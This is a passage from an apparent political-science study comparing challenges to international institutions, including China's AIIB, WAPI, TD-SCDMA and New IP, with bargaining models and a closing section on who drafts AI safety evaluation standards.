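China had assets that the earlier challengers lacked. The G77 could pass resolutions but could not pay for the Common Fund, and most of the states that won orbital positions could not afford a satellite. By 2010 China had the world's second-largest economy and a home market that foreign companies wanted to enter. It could also act alone, so no partner could leave for a better deal, as G77 members did when they signed investment treaties. If the earlier challengers failed mainly because they were poor, China should have done much better. It did found a large bank, but on terms close to the World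 Bank's, and few foreign buyers wanted the technical standards it promoted as its own.

### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

China complained that its votes at the World Bank had not kept pace with its economy. In 2010 the Bank announced a reform that raised the combined voting share of developing and transition countries from 42.60 to 47.19 per cent, but China still had less than 5 per cent. A similar reform of the IMF needed the approval of the US Congress, which held it up for five years.

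Faude and Parizek's *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that China founded the AIIB mainly to put pressure on the World Bank, since China had cheaper ways to pay for roads and power stations. It could have lent more through its own state banks, or put more capital into the Asian Development Bank, which already spent over half its budget on infrastructure. But a larger Chinese stake in that bank would have needed the consent of the members whose shares it diluted, above all Japan and the United States. China also had an economic reason to found the AIIB, since one estimate put Asia's infrastructure needs for 2010–2020 at about $8 trillion.

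On 24 October 2014 China and 21 other Asian states signed an agreement to set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The United States first ignored the project and then urged its allies not to join. American officials feared that the bank would lend with weaker rules on the environment, transparency and the treatment of local people. A government that disliked the World Bank's conditions for resettling villagers could then seek a loan for its dam from the new bank, and the World Bank might relax its conditions to keep the borrower.

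In March 2015 Britain announced that it would join the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days. Australia and South Korea also joined. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, wrote that the United States had perhaps lost its role as "the underwriter of the global economic system". President Obama then denied that he had opposed other countries joining. The bank opened on 16 January 2016 with 57 founding members, without the United States or Japan.

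The allies' entry changed the bank. They demanded a commitment to the established norms of development lending, and China needed them to make the bank more than a regional one. The founders used the World Bank's mandate as a template, and Natalie Lichtenstein, a former senior World Bank official, guided the drafting. The AIIB has an environmental and social policy, and a unit that handles complaints from people its projects affect (AIIB (2026)). Its directors, unlike the World Bank's, do not work at headquarters. Major decisions need three quarters of the votes, and China has 26.64 per cent, so it can block them alone. The United States has a similar veto over changes to the World Bank's charter.

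By July 2019 the AIIB had prepared 45 per cent of its approved investments alone and co-financed the rest with other development banks. When it co-financed a project with the World Bank, the World Bank led the supervision, and the AIIB relied on its judgement of whether the borrower was complying. These loans carried the World Bank's conditions, so they could not undercut them. Projects that the AIIB runs alone are a harder test of its safeguards. So are its investments through commercial banks and funds, which appear often among its 2026 announcements, because a lender that finances a power plant indirectly has less control over how the owner builds it.

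By September 2026 the AIIB had 111 approved members and had approved more than $79 billion for over 400 projects in 43 economies, according to Xinhua's *AIIB annual meeting eyes greater development impact, innovation* (2026). In 2025 it approved $10.6 billion for 57 projects, and it aims for about $20 billion a year by 2030. In April 2026 the bank reported approvals of over $70 billion and disbursements of about $38 billion, a gap that is normal for infrastructure. In October 2026 it signed an updated cooperation agreement with the World Bank Group.

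The IMF and the World Bank changed their rules slightly in China's favour. Congress approved the IMF reform in December 2015, and in 2018 the World Bank's members agreed on a capital increase that would lift China's votes to about 5.7 per cent. The AIIB may have helped bring about these changes, but the Obama administration had wanted the IMF reform for years, and the World Bank needed the capital. Faude and Parizek, who treat the AIIB's founding as a costly signal of China's resolve, concede that the AIIB adjusted more than the World Bank did.

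### WAPI and the limits of a mandate

Wi-Fi signals reach anyone nearby, so a laptop and its access point must check each other's identity and encrypt what they send. The original Wi-Fi encryption was easy to break, and the IEEE, the engineers' association that writes the Wi-Fi standards, was preparing a stronger replacement called 802.11i. In 2003 China announced an alternative, WAPI, and made it compulsory for Wi-Fi products in the country. The encryption algorithm was secret, and only 24 Chinese companies had access to the technology, so a foreign manufacturer had to work with one of them, possibly a competitor.

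*An International Mobile Security Standard Dispute* (Chan, Lee and Oh) describes the size of China's home market as its source of leverage. But in March 2004 Intel said it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China after May (Griffith 2004, *Intel Tells China*). Chinese laptop factories needed such chips, and their foreign customers wanted ordinary Wi-Fi. The US government also warned that the rule would isolate China from the larger world market and appeared to break its WTO commitments (quoted in Rollins 2004). Vice President Dick Cheney raised the matter with Chinese officials in April, and on 21 April Vice Premier Wu Yi announced that China would delay the mandate indefinitely.

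China then sought international recognition for WAPI. The WTO's rule favours international standards, but governments disagree about which ones count. The United States wants standards from bodies such as the IEEE to qualify. According to *The Rise of China in Technology Standards* (Breznitz and Murphree, 2013), a study for a commission of the US Congress, China recognises only standards from UN agencies and formal bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). An ISO vote for WAPI would therefore have made a Chinese mandate somewhat easier to defend legally, while a vote for 802.11i alone would have made it much harder.

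In October 2005 China submitted a revised WAPI to a fast-track ISO ballot, alongside 802.11i. When voting closed in March 2006, 22 per cent of members had backed WAPI and 86 per cent 802.11i, according to InformationWeek. CERNET's *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006), which gives the Chinese side, reports eight votes for WAPI and 24 for 802.11i. The two accounts are consistent if, after abstentions, 36 members voted on WAPI and 28 on 802.11i.

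Some members objected that a closed group had written WAPI, that its developers had not disclosed parts of the technology, and that it did not work with existing Wi-Fi. The secrecy was a serious defect because outside engineers cannot check an encryption method they have not seen. China published the algorithm in January 2006, when the ballot was already under way. The Chinese standards group accused the IEEE of spreading false information and said that 802.11i had hundreds of loopholes. It later asked ISO to investigate what it called a conspiracy led by Intel and the IEEE, as InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat* reports. Both sides had lobbied hard, but the objections about secrecy and compatibility would have been valid anyway. Gao (2008), in *WAPI*, attributes the failure to strong opposition from foreign companies with a stake in the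 market.

China resubmitted WAPI in 2009 and won a majority in January 2010, against American and British opposition. By then Wi-Fi equipment around the world used 802.11i.

### From a Chinese 3G to a shared 4G

China had done better at the ITU some years earlier with TD-SCDMA, a standard for third-generation (3G) mobile phones. Most networks used separate frequencies for sending and receiving, whereas TD-SCDMA switched rapidly between the two on a single frequency, a method called time division.

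In April 1997 the ITU invited proposals for 3G standards. China's telecommunications research academy submitted TD-SCDMA on the deadline, 29 June 1998, in a proposal signed by a minister and two vice-ministers. Whalley, Zhou and An (2009), in *Chinese Experience with Global 3G Standard-Setting*, report that the ITU received 16 proposals and that the other 15 all came from developed countries. The ITU approved TD-SCDMA in May 2000. On 16 March 2001, 3GPP, the industry body that drafts mobile standards in detail, added it to its specifications.

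The European company Siemens helped the Chinese design win approval. Siemens had proposed its own time-division design, but Europe chose W-CDMA instead, so the company put its engineers and $70 million into the Chinese one between 1998 and 2003. The ITU also avoided choosing a winner. It had hoped to merge the proposals into two standards but recommended five, three of which became real competitors in 3G. The owners of the other designs gave up nothing, since ITU approval did not oblige any operator to buy Chinese equipment. The orbital plan of 1988 had similarly left the busy frequencies alone.

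Operators never deployed TD-SCDMA widely outside China, according to TeleGeography's *4G Breaks Through That Great Chinese Wall*. By the end of 2008 it had a trial network in South Korea and a small commercial one in Italy. Even in China it opened only on 31 December 2008, six or seven years after 3G had reached other countries. The government assigned it to China Mobile, the largest operator, and gave the two rival operators the American and European standards. In March 2011 China Mobile had 27 million 3G customers to China Unicom's 18.5 million, a far narrower lead than it had in 2G. It spent an estimated $32 billion on the network, devices and marketing, according to RCR Wireless News' *RIP*, and began to phase the network out after five years.

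Time division itself did well. The 4G standard, LTE, includes both a time-division and a frequency-division mode, so a single phone can support both. Electronics Notes' *What is 3G TD-SCDMA* credits the Chinese system with helping to advance the time-division mode. In a history of the two technologies, Chen, Zhao and Peng (2014) call that mode the evolution of TD-SCDMA and describe its deployment worldwide, but they worked for the academy that developed TD-SCDMA and so had reason to stress the link. The Chinese government withheld licences for the frequency-division mode until February 2015, more than a year after it issued the first 4G licences, which gave the time-division mode a captive market.

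Operators everywhere use 3GPP's specifications for 5G, and most networks in the main 5G frequencies use time division. Chinese companies now compete over what goes into those specifications. In 2016, for example, 3GPP adopted an error-correcting method backed by Huawei for 5G's control signals and another, backed by Qualcomm and others, for its data.

### New IP

In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry challenged the Internet Protocol (IP), the shared format for addressing packets of data that lets networks of any kind exchange traffic. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers in which governments have no votes, maintains it. The Chinese proposal, called "New IP", asked the ITU's standardisation arm to lead the development of a new protocol system and take responsibility for a "top-down design", according to a position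 paper by ETNO, the association of European telecom operators. In Morse and Keohane's terms this was regime shifting, since it would have moved the work from the IETF to an intergovernmental agency.

Huawei said that future services such as holographic calls and remote surgery would need guaranteed speeds and delays that today's internet could not provide. The Internet Society (2020), a non-profit body that supports the IETF, replied that a new protocol would probably produce several incompatible networks. Some of the promised performance was also physically impossible. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so no design can offer a one-millisecond delay between continents. ETNO's members also objected because they might have had to replace equipment before it had paid for itself.

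In July 2020 the sponsors renamed the project "Future Vertical Communications Networks", but according to an Internet Society briefing the substance did not change. That December the proposals came up for decision in two ITU study groups, where companies take part alongside governments. At one group's meeting on 18 December, 116 delegates from 34 countries reached no consensus on the two proposed work items, on consulting the member states about them or on continuing the discussion, as the ITU's *Executive Summary of the SG11 meeting (virtual, 18 December 2020)* (2020) records. Sustained objections were enough to stop New IP without a vote, whereas in Dubai a majority had pushed its text through.

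RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East and had filed objections, reported in January 2021 that the ITU's revised list of future work left out the disputed items. But during 2021, parts of the idea reappeared in narrower proposals, including one on "polymorphic networking" and one on security for 5G services with guaranteed delays.

### Market size, patents and compatibility

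A large home market helped China most when it was bargaining over price. In 2003 Chinese factories made 70 million DVD players, about three quarters of world output, but by 2004 they earned about a dollar on each, while foreign patent holders charged more than $20. China announced a rival disc format, EVD. Consumers ignored it, but the patent holders cut their fee to $13.80. In 3G, nine companies behind W-CDMA capped their royalties for Chinese firms at under 5 per cent of the equipment's price, far below what they charged others. Huawei also used TD-SCDMA, China's own 3G standard, as a threat in its talks with Qualcomm.

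Breznitz and Murphree conclude from such cases and more than sixty interviews that lower royalties were the main benefit of China's unusual standards. In the earlier bargaining example, even an unattractive alternative raises the outside option a little, and a patent holder with millions of Chinese sales at stake may prefer to give a discount. The W-CDMA cap is better evidence than the DVD fee, because the companies gave it specifically to Chinese firms, whereas DVD prices were falling fast anyway. If the cap saved five dollars a phone, it would have had to cover 6.4 billion phones to match what China Mobile spent on TD-SCDMA, although the company would have spent much of that on any 3G network.

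Foreign firms held most of the patents in TD-SCDMA, the standard China sponsored. Nokia held 32 per cent, Ericsson 23 per cent and Siemens 11 per cent, while Datang, the leading Chinese developer, held 9 per cent. A foreign operator that chose TD-SCDMA would therefore still have owed money to the established firms, and would have had fewer phones to sell.

Compatibility mattered most where users gained by connecting to everyone else. The world's laptops already had Wi-Fi and the internet connected billions of people, so a country that switched alone would have lost more than it gained. Huawei and ZTE, China's main makers of telecom equipment, earned much of their income abroad and generally supported international standards. China's ministries also disagreed with one another. One sponsored a Chinese video format called AVS, but the broadcasting regulator, guarding its own authority, announced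 that China would use an international format too. Time-division LTE did better than any of these because an operator could adopt it without cutting its customers off from the rest of the world's 4G networks.

| Challenge | Adoption on paper | Change in incumbents' rules | Material gain | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIIB, 2016 | 57 founders, 111 approved members by 2026 | Modest shifts in IMF and World Bank votes, cause uncertain | Over $79 billion approved, about half paid out | Growing |
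| WAPI, 2003 | Lost the 2006 ballot, won a majority in 2010 | None in Wi-Fi | Little | Never displaced 802.11i |
| TD-SCDMA, 2000 | Approved by the ITU and 3GPP | A third option beside the incumbents' two | Lower royalties, at a high cost | Phase-out from 2014 |
| Time-division 4G | Part of the common LTE standard | Yes, with incumbents' support | Worldwide sales | Continued in 5G |
| New IP, 2019 | No consensus at the ITU | None | None | Fragments in later proposals |

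### Insiders or builders of a separate system

Breznitz and Murphree believe China learned from its defeats. After WAPI it studied the rules of the international bodies, sent more people to their committees and planned master's degrees in standardisation. By 2013, Breznitz and Murphree thought its negotiators were becoming more skilled than the Americans. *Standards, Stakeholders, and Innovation* (Kennedy and Suttmeier, 2008) also describes China's growing involvement in international standards organisations after the WAPI mandate.

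The dates complicate this story, because China had already steered TD-SCDMA through the ITU and 3GPP before it announced WAPI. Its officials knew how to work inside an incumbent body, but they still tried to mandate WAPI. Sixteen years later, in 2019, some Chinese companies and officials again wanted a standard of their own and proposed New IP, another incompatible design. They followed the ITU's procedures, and when they lost they came back with smaller proposals.

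Other observers are less reassured by China's presence in the committees. China Brief's *Huawei's Global Advancement of Alternative Internet Protocols* follows the company's promotion of such designs, and IDSA's *New Internet Protocol*, from an Indian defence institute, asks whether New IP would give the internet "Chinese characteristics". On this view, China could spread its protocols without approval in Geneva, because Chinese companies build mobile networks and data centres across Africa and Asia, often with Chinese loans. A government that buys its network from Huawei might also adopt Huawei's protocols.

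However, a country can depend on a Chinese supplier without using a Chinese standard. Huawei sells equipment that follows 3GPP and IETF specifications because its customers want their phones and websites to work abroad. If another country's national network ran on Chinese protocols and could not exchange traffic with other networks, that would be strong evidence for a separate sphere. TD-SCDMA, the most likely candidate, was hardly used outside China.

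The argument for a separate sphere is stronger in finance, where one lender's loans do not need to be compatible with another's. The AIIB copied the World Bank's safeguards, but China's state-owned policy banks, the China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank, lent far more abroad on terms they negotiated with each borrower.

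## When does a rival institution produce a better common rule, and when a split?

China backed both the AIIB and WAPI with the same wealth and home market, but the AIIB ended up lending alongside the World Bank, while WAPI never displaced ordinary Wi-Fi. IRENA had Germany's money behind it, yet it and the IEA could not agree on all four chapters of a joint report. Something besides a rival's resources must help decide whether it leads to a revised common rule, two rules or nothing.

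### When everyone wants a standard but not the same one

In the 1980s many theorists explained international institutions as remedies for market failure. They argued that states miss gains they all want because they lack information or cannot check whether others keep their promises, and that well-designed institutions solve these problems. Krasner, who had interpreted the New International Economic Order as a struggle for control, argued in "Life on the Pareto Frontier" (1991) that global communications did not work this way. States already knew that some common rule was better than none, but they disagreed over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements under which no party can do better unless another does worse. Better information cannot settle this disagreement, because any move along the frontier leaves some state worse off.

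Krasner found little conflict where states mainly wanted to avoid an outcome bad for all, as with radio frequencies before the 1970s. Conflict grew when new technologies changed what states wanted and what they could do, and relative bargaining power then largely determined the result. No regime formed where power was very unequal and states also disagreed about basic principles. Krasner's clearest examples are radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites), where the stronger states did as they pleased.

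The orbital plan of 1988 fits this account only if power includes more than wealth. The states with the most satellites did not get the rule they preferred, because they needed other governments' cooperation. Anyone who counts every such advantage as power after the event can explain any outcome, so it is better to ask beforehand how each side would fare if the talks failed.

### A worked example

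As a hypothetical example, suppose a common standard is worth 14 in total to two groups of states, the incumbents and the challengers. Under the incumbents' version, the incumbents get 10 and the challengers get 4. Without an agreement, the incumbents would get 6 and the challengers 1. The challengers dislike their share but accept it because 4 is better than 1.

Now the challengers build a credible rival that would give them 5. They refuse a common standard that gives them only 4, and a split would cut the incumbents' payoff from 10 to 6. A revised standard that gives the incumbents 8 and the challengers 6 leaves both sides better off than a split. Other divisions also work if the incumbents get at least 6 and the challengers at least 5. If instead both sides develop strong alternatives, worth 8 to the incumbents and 7 to the challengers, they would need a total of 15 to stay together. The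 common standard yields only 14, so no division can satisfy both.

| Situation | Incumbents' outside option | Challengers' outside option | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 6 | 1 | 7 | The incumbents' version holds, at 10 and 4 |
| Credible rival | 6 | 5 | 11 | A revised standard is possible, for example at 8 and 6 |
| Strong alternatives on both sides | 8 | 7 | 15 | No common standard can hold |

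If a common standard is worth *V* and the two sides' outside options are *a* and *b*, the standard can hold only if *a* + *b* is no greater than *V*. A rival therefore helps the challengers only if their outside option falls within a certain range. If the incumbents' outside option is 6, the challengers' must rise above 4 before they have reason to refuse the old terms, and if it rises above 8, a common standard becomes impossible.

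The revised standard is still worth 14, so the rival has only moved 2 points from one side to the other. The revision can benefit both sides, however, if compliance with the old standard was already falling. Suppose resentful challengers had begun to ignore parts of it, so that the incumbents were getting 7 and the challengers 3. A revision that restores compliance and gives them 8 and 6 then leaves both better off. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* makes a similar argument, that an institution with very unequal benefits is unlikely to keep its members' compliance for long.

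The value of going alone depends heavily on the subject. Faude and Parizek draw on the political scientist Phillip Lipscy, who argues that rivals are more attractive in fields that newcomers can enter easily and where members gain little from others' membership. In Wi-Fi and the internet, entry is hard and members gain a lot from others' membership, so both sides would do poorly alone. This makes a split unlikely but also leaves challengers with little leverage. In development lending, challengers have more leverage and a split is easier to sustain.

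### Costs, promises and latecomers

The example leaves out the cost of building the rival. Suppose the figures are yearly gains and the rival costs the challengers 3 to set up. If the incumbents then revise the standard, the challengers get 6 a year instead of 4 and recover the money during the second year. If the incumbents refuse, the challengers get only 5 a year and need three years to recover it. A government that expects to lose office within a year would not start. Once the challengers have spent the 3, however, it no longer affects their choice, and leaving is worth more to them than staying on the old terms.

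The figures also leave out enforcement, because they are based on the assumption that each side delivers what it signed. Governments brought the agreement for the Common Fund for Commodities into force, but its central account never operated. If the challengers close their rival institution once they have won better terms, their outside option falls back to 1, and the incumbents can return to the old version of the rule. The challengers therefore have a reason to keep the rival running, which costs money and keeps a split possible.

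Finally, the example has two parties, but real standards gain users who had no part in the bargain. A state that joins ten years later finds the shares already settled and has an even weaker outside option than the original challengers had. If two standards are in use, its first large equipment purchase may tie it to one of them. Such purchases also make the two standards harder to reunite. Suppose that after some years a merger would require 4 points' worth of new equipment and retraining. A common standard once worth 14 would then be worth only 10. Outside options of 6 and 5 total 11, so the two parties would no longer gain from a deal.

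### Building a rival to prove that the threat is real

If everyone knew the figures, the incumbents would offer 6 as soon as they saw that the challengers could get 5 elsewhere, and no rival institution would be needed. Faude and Parizek argue that rival institutions arise because the incumbents don't know how determined the challengers are, and the challengers have reason to exaggerate. Complaining inside the old institution is easy, so it is weak evidence of determination. Gradually ceasing to comply suggests that the challengers are not ready for a confrontation. Founding a new institution, or moving the work to another existing one, takes money and diplomatic effort and may fail in public, so governments that do it are probably serious. By choosing a multilateral rival instead of acting alone, they also show that they still want to cooperate.

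Faude and Parizek use a diagram in which each axis measures how far one side changes its behaviour to suit the other. Creating a rival institution moves both sides to a point where neither changes much. Both lose immediately, unless the old rules gave almost everything to the incumbents. The challengers therefore usually benefit from a rival only if it restarts the talks, whereas in the worked example they gain a point by leaving and would go even if the incumbents never gave way.

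After the break, both sides would prefer a single set of rules again, but each would prefer its own. Faude and Parizek expect them to move closer through small reciprocal concessions, in which one institution amends its rules and the other responds. The two may end up governing the same activity together or dividing the subject so that their rules no longer overlap. The longer this takes, the more both sides lose. The worst outcome is that the conflicting rules become permanent.

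The argument applies only under five conditions. The old institution must share its benefits unevenly between two groups. Each group must be able to act as a unit, and the groups must be about equally powerful. The talks must have failed because the challengers could not prove their resolve. Both sides must then be willing to trade concessions. Few cases meet all five, as Faude and Parizek concede. The New International Economic Order fails the conditions on unity and equal power. WAPI probably fails the fourth, since American firms and officials had little doubt that China meant to enforce its mandate and opposed it for that reason.

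Their first case is the AIIB, whose founders attracted European members by copying the World Bank's rules. They acknowledge that a rival so similar to the World Bank is a weaker threat to it, but reply that China now has a bank of its own and could make its rules less compatible later. That is plausible, although European shareholders would resist such a change. Accommodation may therefore be less settled than the co-financing agreements suggest.

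### Genetically modified crops

The second case is a much sharper conflict of rules. The United States treats genetically modified products like conventional ones, while the European Union applies the precautionary principle, which lets a government restrict a product before science has proved it harmful. WTO rules let a country restrict such imports only on the basis of a sound scientific analysis or a relevant international standard. These rules favoured the exporters, and the importers could not change them inside the WTO.

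They moved the subject to the Convention on Biological Diversity, whose members adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety in 2000. It allows a country to refuse a living modified organism despite a "lack of scientific certainty" about its danger. The United States and Canada had tried to bring the issue back to the WTO at its Seattle meeting in 1999, but the importers pointed to the talks already under way elsewhere. Because of the resulting conflict, exporters faced separate markets with different requirements and lost economies of scale, and governments had to work out which set of rules applied to a shipment.

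According to Faude and Parizek, the two regimes then adjusted. The Protocol's negotiators exempted a considerable part of the trade from its main procedure, which requires the importing country's consent in advance. In 2006 a WTO panel decided a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina against the EU. Faude and Parizek read the panel's report as leaving each country free to decide how strictly to regulate its own market, and as more open to precaution than earlier WTO decisions.

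The ruling is weaker evidence of accommodation than they suggest. The panel also found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that bans by several member states lacked a proper risk assessment. It declined to apply the Protocol because the complaining countries were not parties to it. The case is therefore better evidence that a rival rule can survive beside an older one than that the older institution accommodated it. Importers kept their restrictions mainly because the European market was large enough for exporters to put up with them.

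### What the challengers object to

*Coordination or conflict* (Faude and Fuss, 2020) instead explains the outcome by why governments are dissatisfied with an existing institution. Governments that reject its substantive rules found a rival to change policy, and conflict follows because the incumbents have just defended those rules. Governments that accept the rules but want more votes have no reason to write different ones, so the old and new institutions can coordinate. Coordination is also possible when governments think the existing bodies leave a necessary job undone, since they will design the new body to fit beside the others.

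Faude and Fuss test each link with one case. IRENA is their example of a dispute about substance. Its founders thought the IEA favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power, and the IEA was spending only 2 per cent of its budget on renewables in 2009. The AIIB is their example of a dispute about votes. China had objected to its voting share in the World Bank but did not ask for a different theory of development.

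The Global Environment Facility (GEF) was created to fill a funding gap. In 1989 France questioned the World Bank's ability to pay for projects with global environmental benefits and proposed a separate fund. The GEF began as a three-year pilot to cover the extra costs poor countries incurred in meeting environmental treaties. Its founders gave existing institutions a part in running it. The World Bank managed the money and the projects, the UN Environment Programme handled strategy, and the UN Development Programme handled preparatory studies.

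The three cases illustrate the argument persuasively but give it little further support. The GEF's founders did not challenge anybody, and Faude and Fuss accept the objection that its design may have prevented conflict from the start. Their evidence of conflict in energy consists largely of statements by governments. In 2015, for example, Australia's energy minister defended coal exports by citing an IEA forecast that fossil fuels would meet 75 per cent of the world's energy demand in 2040. These statements show a dispute over coal, but neither agency can bind a government, so no country had to choose between their rules. The two agencies' joint policy database looks more like coordination than conflict.

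Two explanations also predict the same outcome for the AIIB. Faude and Fuss would expect coordination because China never disputed the World Bank's lending rules. But the AIIB's European members had demanded established safeguards, and if that demand mattered, China's motive alone was not enough to produce coordination. A bank whose founders wanted more votes but didn't need any incumbents to join would help test which explanation is right.

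Faude and Fuss's idea does fairly well outside their sample. The sponsors of New IP and WAPI objected to the design of existing standards, and conflict followed both times. The orbital coalition also objected to a substantive rule, first come, first served, and ended with a compromise. But it worked inside the ITU, and Faude and Fuss deal only with governments that create a new institution. Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl (2016), in *Varieties of contested multilateralism*, draw a similar line between contests over an institution's policies and contests over its political order. They argue that the second kind matters more for the institution's constitutional quality, for better or worse. Two banks could thus coordinate even as the way each one governs itself changes in important ways.

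### Which institution defers, and which does what

Founders' motives matter when a rival institution is created, but what happens later depends partly on how the institutions relate to one another. Political scientists who compare regime complexes look particularly at hierarchy, meaning that other bodies accept one institution's right to set the definitive rule, and division of labour, meaning that institutions do different jobs or serve different regions. Both give governments fewer opportunities to choose the least demanding body.

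Financial regulation has both a hierarchy and a division of labour. More than twenty bodies write standards for particular subjects, such as banking, securities and accounting, under the oversight of the Financial Stability Board. Emerging economies have complained about their small influence there, but they have not set up competing bodies. Peacekeeping has a hierarchy but little division of labour. Regional organisations run missions much like the UN's, but they rely on its resources and prefer to act under its legal authority. In climate policy, dozens of institutions do specialised work with none in charge, and emissions cuts have been patchy. The agreements on plants, patents and biodiversity have neither a hierarchy nor a division of labour, and governments have often played one body off against another.

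The AIIB has accepted a modest hierarchy by letting the World Bank supervise the projects the two banks finance together. IRENA and the IEA have no hierarchy between them and divide their work only partly, so both publish scenarios of the same future. New IP threatened an existing division of labour, because the ITU would have started designing protocols that the IETF already maintained.

It is harder to say how much hierarchy itself improves compliance. Governments that already agree are more willing to accept a hierarchy and more likely to comply, so high compliance may result from that agreement rather than the hierarchy. Overlapping institutions have also worked together without a hierarchy in at least one clear case. During the euro crisis, neither the IMF nor any of the European institutions outranked the others, but the governments that supplied the loans made them cooperate. Where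 hierarchy does keep rules consistent, it does so by denying unhappy members an alternative, so their dissatisfaction may build up until they create a competing institution.

### An objection to the concept

In *Contested or competitive multilateralism* (2016), the legal scholar Gráinne de Búrca asked what the idea of contested multilateralism adds to existing ways of describing overlapping authorities, including legal pluralism, the fragmentation of international law and regime complexity. Faude and Fuss cite the article for the point that research on overlap has neglected why governments create it. Surveying the field in *Contesting focality in global health governance* (2024), Gatti places de Búrca among the more optimistic writers, who stress that institutions collaborate and adapt, and contrasts them with those who expect incoherence, competition and greater inequality of power.

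Morse and Keohane anticipated part of this objection. They presented their concept as a description and said it did not explain when contests occur or how they end. They also listed collapse without lasting effect among the possible results. The concept does add a focus on deliberate challenges rather than accidental overlap.

The objection about motives is harder to answer, because it affects which cases scholars examine. Morse and Keohane's definition requires the new rules to conflict with the old ones or significantly modify them. The GEF fails this requirement, and the AIIB barely meets it. A researcher who applied the definition strictly would exclude most peaceful cases from the start and so find that rival institutions produce conflict. If the researcher instead counted every overlapping body as a rival, they would find far more harmony, much of it among bodies that never competed.

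### The cases compared

The table therefore includes the GEF, which was never a rival, for contrast. Each row gives the most important resource that the challengers brought.

| Case | Strategy | Challengers' resources | Incumbents' reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New International Economic Order, 1974 | Programme voted by the General Assembly | A majority, and briefly OPEC's oil | Delay, separate deals, patents moved to trade talks | Few rules changed |
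| Orbital plan, 1988 | Bloc voting inside the ITU | A majority whose cooperation satellite operators needed | Conceded little-used bands | Common rule revised |
| Dubai treaty, 2012 | Majority vote inside the ITU | A majority | Refused to sign | Two treaties in force |
| IRENA, 2009 | New agency | German diplomacy, then Emirati money | Opposed it, then joined and cooperated | Two agencies, partly coordinated |
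| AIIB, 2016 | New bank | Chinese capital | The United States objected, its allies joined | Similar safeguards, joint lending |
| WAPI, 2003 | National mandate, then an ISO ballot | China's home market | Threatened to withhold chips, won the 2006 ballot | Incumbents' standard kept its place |
| TD-SCDMA, 2000 | Proposal inside the ITU and 3GPP | Home market and a European partner | Accepted it as one option among several | Time division became part of a shared 4G |
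| New IP, 2019 | Shift from the IETF to the ITU | Large Chinese companies | Blocked consensus | No change |
| Cartagena Protocol, 2000 | Shift from the WTO to the biodiversity convention | The European market | Complaint at the WTO | Conflicting rules, partly separated |
| GEF, 1991 | New fund beside existing bodies | Donors' money | Helped to run it | Division of labour |

Failure is at least as common in these rows as fragmentation. Only the Dubai treaty and the Cartagena Protocol left governments with conflicting texts. Challengers got the least where incumbents could easily carry on without them, as lenders and investors did in the 1970s and the internet's engineers did in 2020. They got more where incumbents needed something from them. Satellite operators needed protection from interference, and European governments wanted a seat in a bank that would lend across Asia. A large market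 protected European restrictions on crops, which a country can apply alone, but could not save WAPI, which needed foreign companies' cooperation.

The ten cases in the table are too few to establish a rule, and they are not independent. China is the main challenger in four, and four took place wholly or partly in the ITU; TD-SCDMA and New IP are in both groups. Other scholars might classify some outcomes differently, particularly IRENA's. Benjamin Faude co-wrote both articles that supply theories of accommodation, and in each he and his co-author call their case studies plausibility probes, which check whether a theory deserves a proper test.

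The selection of these cases is a more serious problem than their number. They all became well known because somebody built or proposed something visible. A coalition that won its reform with a private threat would leave no new institution to study, and Morse and Keohane's sequence implies that such quiet successes should occur. A rival that never got beyond its founders' first meetings would also be hard to find. Leaving out the quiet successes makes outside options look less useful than they are, while leaving out the early failures makes rival institutions look more promising. Neither of Faude's articles estimates how many of either there have been.

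## Who writes AI safety standards now, and who is left out?

Most earlier challengers faced rules that were already in use, such as registered orbital positions or the encryption in every new laptop. In AI safety, a network of nine countries and the European Union is still working out how to test advanced models, larger committees are writing more general standards, and hardly any of the results are binding yet. States outside the network have little to overturn, but they have no part in drafting the tests that later rules may depend on.

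### What a safety standard for AI can contain

A safety standard can specify a test method, meaning the questions evaluators ask a model and how they grade its answers. It can set a risk threshold, the result at which a developer must act, such as by adding safeguards or delaying a release. Some standards require developers to prepare a plan for incidents or to let outside experts examine a model.

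Whether a model crosses a safety threshold can depend on how it is tested. Suppose governments agree that a model needs extra safeguards if it can answer 70 per cent of 200 questions about attacking computer networks. The model answers 120 correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses the other 50. One evaluator counts refusals as failures, reports a score of 60 per cent and clears the model. Another rephrases the refused questions until the model responds, gets 40 more correct answers and reports 80 per cent. They applied the same threshold but reached opposite conclusions because nobody had agreed how to treat refusals.

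AI standards, like most standards, are mostly voluntary. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), standards bodies had by then mainly produced definitions and guidance on managing risk, and had done much less on testing. Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026) reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, called a binding global agreement essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

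### A network of ten members

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the Network's coordinator, a role that involves helping to shape its work. The American institute and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already dropped the word "safety" from their names that year.

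The members do not all describe the Network's purpose the same way. The British announcement referred to public trust and spreading the benefits of AI. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, gave a more national account. Its *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) described the aim of American participation as promoting technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

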